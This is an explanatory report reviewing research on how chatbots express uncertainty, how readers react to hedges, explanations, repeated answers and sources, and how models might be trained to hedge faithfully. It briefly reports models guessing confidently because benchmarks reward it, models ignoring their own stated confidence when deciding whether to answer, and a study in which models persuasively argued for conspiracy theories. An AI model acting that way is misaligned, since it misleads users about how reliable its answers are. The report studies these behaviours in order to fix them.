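| Group | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, unhedged answers | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, hedged answers |
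|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 33.0% | n/a |
| First-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% |

People in the first-person group did better than the plain group even on answers without a hedge, which suggests that "I'm not sure" made them warier of the whole system. Impersonal hedges affected only the answers they were attached to. They also reduced accuracy on right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%, while first-person hedges reduced it by only three or four points. Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory, so it is more a lead for further research than a firm result.

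Participants' explanations of the hedges fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to limits of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a difficult question or conflicting sources (51.5% against 41.3%). Only the first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore prefer "It's not clear", although the evidence that this wording protects them from errors is weaker.

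A few participants gave more cynical explanations, such as that the AI hedged to avoid responsibility or to seem more human. Readers who believe this have little reason to take a hedge as a sign that they should check the claim.

### What readers infer and what the model's confidence shows

Steyvers and colleagues tested how readers judge answers when the strength of the wording does depend on the model's confidence. The 301 participants in the two main experiments each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities, using the probability of the chosen letter for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia questions.

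They then compared people's estimates with the model's confidence in two ways. The first was calibration error. A program sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If people estimated, on average, a 90% chance that each answer in a group was right, and 70% of the answers were right, that group's error would be 20 points. The calibration gap is how much larger this error is for people's estimates than for the model's own confidence.

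The second measure was AUROC, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap is the AUROC of the model's confidence minus the AUROC of people's estimates.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
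| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the models' usual explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and only 2 for GPT-4o-mini. The discrimination gap was 0.14 to 0.19 for all three. People's estimates picked out wrong answers only slightly better than guessing, although the models' token probabilities contained a usable signal. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the exam answers.

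The calibration gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were chosen from. Someone who assumes a chatbot is usually right would be less mistaken on the larger set.

All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. The sizes of the two gaps may have changed, because newer models may differ in accuracy, in the quality of their confidence and in the tone of their usual explanations. Readers' reactions to "I am not sure" and to longer explanations appeared with text from all three models and may persist with newer ones, though people may learn to read hedges differently as they gain experience with chatbots.

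The second experiment measured these reactions directly. Its 179 participants saw responses that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The responses gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Participants' estimates clearly rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so even these crude hedges conveyed relative confidence.

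Each increase in length also raised people's estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with a long explanation, 0.57 with only the hedge). If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" and then writes three fluent paragraphs, the added length may therefore partly offset the hedge.

In this experiment the wording did not depend on the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated matched wording afterwards by keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to fit the confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. People's estimates were then better calibrated for all three models, and the discrimination gap shrank by about a third to two thirds (last column of the table).

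Nobody used a chatbot with matched wording, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 20 points, still better than with the usual explanations. A supplementary experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

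Telling a model to hedge can change the content of its answer as well as its tone. To produce a doubtful explanation, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, whatever its actual confidence. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. But when the researchers told it to express doubt in a few words, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and then chose a wrong answer. This risk is one reason researchers have tried to train models to hedge accurately instead.

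Matched wording improved people's estimates of the AI's accuracy, but not their own answers to the exam questions. In 82% of cases they gave the same answer as the AI. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the AI, even when they correctly suspected it was wrong.

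## Why do chatbots express so little doubt, and can they be trained to express it accurately?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT have long displayed a notice that they can make mistakes, and many now link to web pages that support their answers. The notice is the same under every answer, so it can't help a reader decide which claim to check. Links help only people who open them, and participants in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues usually didn't do so.

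Hedges in the text could show readers which claims are doubtful, but models seldom write them unprompted. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without special instructions, the models often wrote no hedges, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question asked repeatedly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The companies say they want their models to express uncertainty. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. The company's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that, under the spec, a model should indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong.

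Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be useful, but not in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and it treats deliberately vague answers, written to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the qualities that its passage on honesty asks for, so Anthropic also objects to hedging too little.

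Models may not behave as either document describes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. A model's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded, and some of those rewards discourage hedging.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess when they are unsure. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but it gets nothing for answering "I don't know". They prove that on any question marked this way, "I don't know" is never the model's best choice, whatever it believes about the answer.

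"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score that response below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's post shows how this affects rankings, with results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA's factual questions. The last two rows below show the same results with penalties for wrong answers.

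| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score if only right answers count | 22 | 24 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a point were deducted for each error, o4-mini would score much lower than the other model, and both would score below 0, which is what a program that always answered "I don't know" would get.

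Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the year Mary Anning died.

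| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already work like this, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

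Stating the target matters because developers are unlikely to agree on how bad an error is. A model that is told the penalty for a wrong answer can adjust how cautious it is, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one will each do well under some penalties and badly under others. Kalai and colleagues also want the main tests changed in this way, because they think a separate test of honesty would do little while hundreds of others reward guessing.

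This argument explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. If a model writes "I think she died in 1851," a grader who looks only at the date will mark it the same as an unhedged answer. Such a test gives developers no reason to train models either toward accurate hedging or away from it.

### Raters and the tone of an answer

Human raters may also discourage hedging. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have raters compare its answers, then train it to write more like the ones the raters preferred. If raters like decisive answers, the model will learn to sound decisive.

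Yona and colleagues consider an objection to their own proposals, that users may find constant hedging tiresome and take it for incompetence. They reply that a model can hedge only the date or line of code that is doubtful. They offer no measurements for either the objection or the reply. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the objection some support, since first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. Human judges in the *MetaFaith* study preferred answers with better hedging in 83% of comparisons, but the answers they rejected also came from models told to express uncertainty, so the judges never had to choose between a hedge and a flat assertion.

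The later stages of training also seem to make a model's probabilities less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning (training in which software rewards some outputs over others), the model's probabilities closely matched the share of answers that were correct, but afterwards they didn't. Yona and colleagues cite several other studies in which this kind of training made models more overconfident.

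However, going back to the earlier version of the model wouldn't produce good hedges, because it learned mainly from internet text written in an authoritative tone, which contains few expressions of doubt. In the *MetaFaith* study, two such models matched their wording to their confidence slightly less well than their chat versions did, even with the best of several instructions. Later training may therefore weaken the confidence signal while making the model better at expressing it when asked.

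### Measuring whether the words match the confidence

Yona and colleagues think developers should aim for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the strength of a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence in each claim. A model should say "I'm confident" when it would probably give the same answer again and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a different one. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors because it requires no knowledge of the outside world. For example, a model that gives the same date in six samples out of ten only has to detect this and choose a suitable phrase.

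To score an answer, a program goes through four steps:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It asks the question k more times to measure the model's intrinsic confidence in each claim: conf = 1 − (contradicting answers / k).
3. It estimates the decisiveness of each claim, which is the probability a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone. In practice a second language model makes this estimate.
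4. It averages the gaps between the two and subtracts the result from 1: faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose that, for the Mary Anning answer, no new sample contradicts the date 1799 and four in ten contradict 1851. The model's confidence is then 1.0 in the first date and 0.6 in the second. Suppose also that a plain statement has a decisiveness of 1.0 and "I think" has 0.6, which is close to the value people give the phrase.

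| Wording | Decisiveness, 1799 | Decisiveness, 1851 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "I think" before the year of death | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "I think" before the year of birth | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A hedge on the wrong claim scores lower than no hedge at all.

A model that usually gives consistent answers could score well on a simple average of faithfulness without ever expressing doubt. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, finds the average faithfulness in each band, and gives every band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness is very high in the top band and very low in the bottom one.

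Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically have a cMFG of 0.5 to 0.7, and describe 0.5 as the score for wording that has no relation to confidence. But uninformative wording can score higher. If a model hedged every claim equally, so that readers gave each one a 50% chance of being true, its wording would be off by 0.25 on average across the bands, and its cMFG would be 0.75. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean that a model has learned where to hedge, or only that it hedges more.

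In the *MetaFaith* study, the 16 models averaged 0.36 to 0.54 over ten sets of questions without instructions about uncertainty. With the best of several simple instructions for each set, such as a request to express doubt where appropriate, they averaged 0.50 to 0.62. However, for 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness had a weak correlation or none with average confidence across the sets of questions (−0.22 to 0.23).

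These scores are also imprecise, because the second language model's ratings of decisiveness had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's ratings. cMFG can also be misleading for a model whose confidence covers only part of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a revised version, on which GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both with a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

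### Do models have a consistent code of their own?

All of these scores assume that a model means what people mean by a phrase. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. That would confuse a new reader, but someone who learned the habit could correct for it, and so could software. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have such consistent habits. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, with no more than one hedge per sentence. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it.

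The phrases kept their meaning fairly well within one kind of task but less well across tasks. If an analyst learned what GPT-5's phrases meant from one set of questions, the analyst's estimates of the model's confidence would be off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from that set and 26 points on questions from a different set. Across all 13 models, the average error ranged from 8 to 16 points within a task and from 12 to 29 points across tasks.

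Some of this shift probably just reflects how easy the questions are. On an easy set, a model is consistent about nearly everything, including the answers it hedges, so "I think" will accompany higher confidence there. Liu and Cohan found that for several models the confidence behind each phrase rose with accuracy on the task, which fits this explanation. But a reader who sees only one answer doesn't know how hard that kind of question is for the model, so they still can't tell how much confidence "I think" conveys.

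Models also used different phrases to express similar levels of confidence. Within a task, a model's average confidence typically varied from phrase to phrase by only 8% to 29% of its mean, although its confidence in individual answers usually ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models used each phrase more consistently from task to task, but they didn't distinguish between phrases any better.

A reader can learn something from whether one of these models hedged, but not much from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly". The models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one task to the next, but mostly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. It stayed high for only one of the five models whose results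 they highlight.

### Prompts that ask for self-reflection

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. In the *MetaFaith* method, one language model writes a system prompt (standing instructions for a whole conversation) to help a second model hedge better. The most effective prompts describe the second model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging phrases. Others tell it to reflect on its confidence before answering. The method requires no retraining, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

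Across the question sets, these prompts raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. The results below are for PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The middle column gives results for prompts that included examples of hedges but didn't mention self-awareness.

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Full prompt |
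|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each gain came from the examples alone. The description of self-awareness added the rest, so the wording of the prompt also matters.

None of these scores is above the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything to the same moderate degree. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to suspect that the models were partly doing this. They gave four models the same kind of prompt and found that the hedging phrases became harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of confidence behind its phrases fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompts made models sound less certain, which was an improvement, but didn't make the meanings of the hedges clearer.

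Methods that aim to match a model's confidence to its accuracy don't automatically make its wording reflect that confidence. Liu and colleagues combined three of these methods with a simple request for hedges. Temperature scaling left cMFG about the same or raised it a little, but the other two methods cut it from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29.

### Training on matched hedges

Developers can also train a model on examples in which the hedges match the model's confidence. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method by Eikema and colleagues, does this with sentence templates.

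Yona and colleagues point out that any fixed set of training examples can become inaccurate, because the right hedge depends on what the model has learned, and training can change that. If the examples pair "I don't know" with a fact the model has learned, they train it to express doubt that doesn't match its confidence. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its confidence. It would then look faithful on the test questions but hedge unnecessarily on questions about a rare name that it can answer confidently.

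Reinforcement learning does not rely on fixed examples, because software can measure the model's confidence as it changes during training. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question, with a confidence score after every sentence. Software rewarded each answer mainly for scores that matched the model's intrinsic confidence, and also for being correct, for scores that matched accuracy and for following the format. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

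Their new ingredient is metacognitive feedback. The model also has to predict what share of its own confidence scores will turn out to be faithful. The program compares this prediction with the true share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

When an answer's scores are more faithful than average for its group, the program multiplies that part of the reward by 1 + Z. If the true share is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.8, Z is 1 and that part doubles. If the model predicts 0.3, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Over thousands of answers, this small difference favours those in which the model assessed itself accurately.

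In a second stage, another language model turns the numbers into hedges and edits the answer so that it reads naturally. A developer can change the style of the hedges for different readers without repeating the expensive training.

The table shows averages over ten sets of questions for two small open models. Faithfulness here is the revised cMFG.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
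|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Self-reflection prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training on matched hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The models were trained only on 2,000 questions from PopQA, so the other nine sets tested whether the training generalized. Qwen3-8B did not generalize when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its faithfulness was 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on a set of questions about detecting hallucinations. The version with metacognitive feedback scored 0.82 on that set. The extra feedback made much less difference with Llama.

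Uniform hedging is unlikely to explain the best results. They are above 0.75, and on PopQA the trained models matched their scores to their confidence about equally well at every confidence level. A model that hedged everything moderately would do badly when its confidence was very high or very low.

The method is sensitive to the choice of training questions. Liu and colleagues picked questions on which the model had rated its own hedging either very high or very low. When they picked questions at random, Qwen3-8B still became much better at describing its uncertainty, with a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

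Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Eikema's method, with an average win rate of about 97% for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. The study did not test whether the hedges led anyone to check the right claims. Because this training changes the model itself, only the companies behind the main chatbots could apply it to their closed models. Those models are also likely to be far larger than any in the study, which trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

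### Honest mistakes

Faithful wording doesn't help with errors the model makes consistently, such as giving the wrong opening year for the library. The unhedged answer "The library opened in 1961" then counts as faithful, and adding a hedge would lower its score.

Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. They compare a good model to a good doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a guess, even though the doctor is sometimes wrong. They also prefer hedging doubtful answers to withholding them, because withholding them would also lose the correct ones.

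This is a good defence of hedging over silence, but a reader who copies down 1961 is just as wrong when the model's error is "honest" as when the model is bluffing. The annotations by Zhang and colleagues showed that such cases aren't rare. If better hedging taught readers to trust unhedged sentences more, these errors could do more harm than they do now.

The definition of faithfulness is also flawed because it requires two different measures to be equal. Decisiveness is the chance a reader gives a claim of being true, while intrinsic confidence is how often the model repeats it. Suppose a model repeats its answer in 90% of samples, and answers of that kind are right 70% of the time. A perfectly faithful model would write something like "almost certainly", and readers would overestimate its accuracy by 20 points. Faithful hedges are useful to readers only as far as the model's consistency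 predicts the truth, which is why the reinforcement learning study also rewarded agreement between confidence and accuracy.

### Models don't act on the confidence they state

A person who says they are only 60% sure will normally refuse a bet that they need to be 90% sure to take. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave this way. They asked each model for its confidence and told it that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for declining to answer, and lose a set penalty, from 0.1 to 100 points, for a wrong answer. As in the scheme by Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

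The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its choices about whether to answer agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Among the ten models compared, this figure ranged from 12% to 62%. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

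Wang and colleagues then had a program, rather than the models, withhold any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't used.

The confidence the models reported wasn't very accurate, though. Even when the program decided whether to answer, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Most badly underestimated how often they were wrong on this exam, and no decision rule can fully make up for that. When the models made the decision themselves, they also failed to act on the doubts they did report.

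This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will withhold an answer, because Kumaran compared answers under one fixed set of conditions. A model can withhold its least confident answers under those conditions even if it does not require more confidence when errors are more serious. Wang and colleagues tested whether models make that adjustment, which a chatbot needs to do to be more careful about the dose of a medicine than about a film's release date.

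Their result shows that stating a penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, isn't enough to make today's models cautious. The proposal could still work if developers trained models to score well under such penalties, but this experiment tested only finished models. Until then, developers who need an assistant to hold back doubtful answers can apply the threshold in separate software, as Wang and colleagues did.

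## Does it help more to say why an answer is doubtful?

A hedge shows readers that a claim is uncertain, but not what might be wrong with it or how to check it. An explanation could include both. By default, though, chatbots mostly write explanations that support their answers, and in experiments these explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Sources, conflicting answers and specific doubts are more useful for catching errors, but only if people look at them.

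### Arguments, doubts and evidence

People use the word "explanation" for at least three kinds of text. Here is an example of each for the claim that Mary Anning died in 1851. The first two examples are invented.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | Anning lived and worked in Lyme Regis throughout the 1840s and died there in 1851, at about 52. |
| Account of what may be wrong | The year of death may be wrong. The model may have confused it with the date of a memorial. |
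| Evidence the reader can inspect | A link to an encyclopedia entry that gives her death as 9 March 1847, or a list of ten other answers from the model, six with 1851 and four with 1847. |

The argument sounds reasonable, and the age fits the year of birth, so a reader who checks the arithmetic will feel reassured. The explanation of what may be wrong gives the reader something specific to look up. The encyclopedia entry settles the question, while the other answers show only that the model is inconsistent.

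Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility (whether it makes sense to people), utility (whether it helps them reach their goal), and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model produced its output). An argument can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a chatbot can write a convincing case for 1851 that has nothing to do with why it chose that year.

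Many readers don't make this distinction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its supporting details as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer. (Three of the researchers had also worked on the medical experiment with hedges.)

### Arguments persuade even when they are wrong

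Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared arguments with evidence. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to be hard to judge, and half were true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had based on those passages, and a fourth saw both. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

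The single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy on those claims and on the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

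Across all the claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right less often than people who had no help, and less often than if they had tossed a coin. Giving them the passages as well didn't significantly improve their accuracy on these claims, although they spent as long as people who read only the passages.

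Whether an explanation helps on average therefore depends on how often it is wrong. At the accuracies in the table, people would do better with the passages than with the explanation only if more than about 30% of explanations were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, which favours the explanation, but a reader who wants to catch the remaining mistakes is still better off with the passages.

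Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with a newer model. The 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The assistant's answers came with an explanation written by GPT-4o, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
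| Agreement with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes across each row show the effect of the explanation more clearly. It increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and it more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, when they had most reason to ask one. Some of this effect may come from length alone. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length also raised people's confidence.

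### Arguing both sides

One way to keep a single argument from misleading readers is to show them the opposing argument too. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the explanation was right, because people had to choose between two arguments instead of accepting one. At these rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the single explanation were wrong more than 40% of the time.

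The choice was hard because GPT-3.5 could make up support for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation against it correctly put him fifth, but the one in favour only repeated that he was third, and some people believed it.

When people explained their decisions, 42% of their comments referred to which side was more convincing. Another 27% mentioned that both sides reached the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed the right answer.

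That clue may be rarer with models that can argue well for any position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had several frontier models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and could change beliefs substantially in either direction. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief. Later corrections could undo the effect of the false arguments. The researchers allowed the models to lie, so the experiment doesn't measure how often chatbots make false arguments by mistake.

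### When an explanation contradicts itself

An explanation can also expose an error by accident. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, some people saw only a wrong explanation and still judged the claim correctly. The reason they gave most often was a contradiction (41% of cases). For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

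Kim and colleagues found that three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

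So contradictions help, but most people still accepted answers that the explanation disproved. The comparison is also uncertain because the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a larger gap, with 85% agreement when the assistant's response was consistent and 62% when inconsistent. The gap was even wider among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

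Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. This would be easier than detecting false claims in general, because the software would need only the answer. But it would miss any error that the explanation consistently supports.

### Showing the model's other answers

Readers can look for contradictions between answers by asking the same question again, but in ordinary chat this doesn't seem to help much. Kim and colleagues had their 16 ChatGPT users repeat each task with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people kept the same final answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although it can also repeat the same error consistently.

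Comparing several long answers by eye is also hard work. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *RELIC*, watched five people check facts by generating repeated answers to the same question. Nobody generated more than five, and one person said that comparing more than three was too much. The researchers then built the RELIC tool, which checks each claim in the main answer against 20 other samples, much as Zhang and colleagues did to train SpanUQ. It marks key words with a blue bar for support and an orange bar for contradiction, and readers can click a bar to see the sentences it is based on. RELIC also turns a claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's profession?", and finds each sample's answer so the reader can see the alternatives.

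Ten people used RELIC to correct an early OpenAI model's biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. All ten considered the number of supporting samples the most important clue, but they disagreed about claims that most samples left out. Two people deleted such claims. Another kept minor details as long as no sample contradicted them. One person kept the phrase "after much trial and error", which no other sample supported, because it seemed plausible.

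Several people made doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The samples gave different years for Featherstone's entry into a hall of fame, all after 2000, so one person changed "2007" to "2000s". Others replaced a doubtful birthplace with the name of the state. A list of alternatives makes such edits possible because it shows which part of the claim the samples agree on, while a hedge only weakens the claim.

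Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study shows how people use such a tool but can't show whether it reduces their errors. Three participants also wanted evidence from outside the model, including one who had seen models make mistakes while sounding confident.

Disagreement between answers doesn't always worry readers. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) tested a system that showed several complete answers at once and found no significant effect on how people rated it. In interviews, people said they checked whether the answers agreed, but some took differences as a sign of broad knowledge, especially when they had asked for advice. That interpretation makes sense when a question has several good answers. But if two answers give different dates for the same death, at least one is wrong, and a designer may need to point this out.

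### Sources that few people open

A source can expose errors that the model makes every time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding only links to bare answers raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. No other addition they tested improved both figures by a clear margin.

Adding an explanation to the links raised readers' accuracy by about 6 points when the assistant's answer was right and lowered it by about 9 when the answer was wrong. The combination would therefore give higher average accuracy than links alone unless the assistant were wrong more than about 43% of the time. As with the Wikipedia passages, the explanation improves the average result but makes errors harder to catch.

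Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they could. People opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any, similar to the rate in the medical experiment. The 16 people the researchers watched over video calls checked sources 64% of the time, so being observed may make people look more careful than they usually are.

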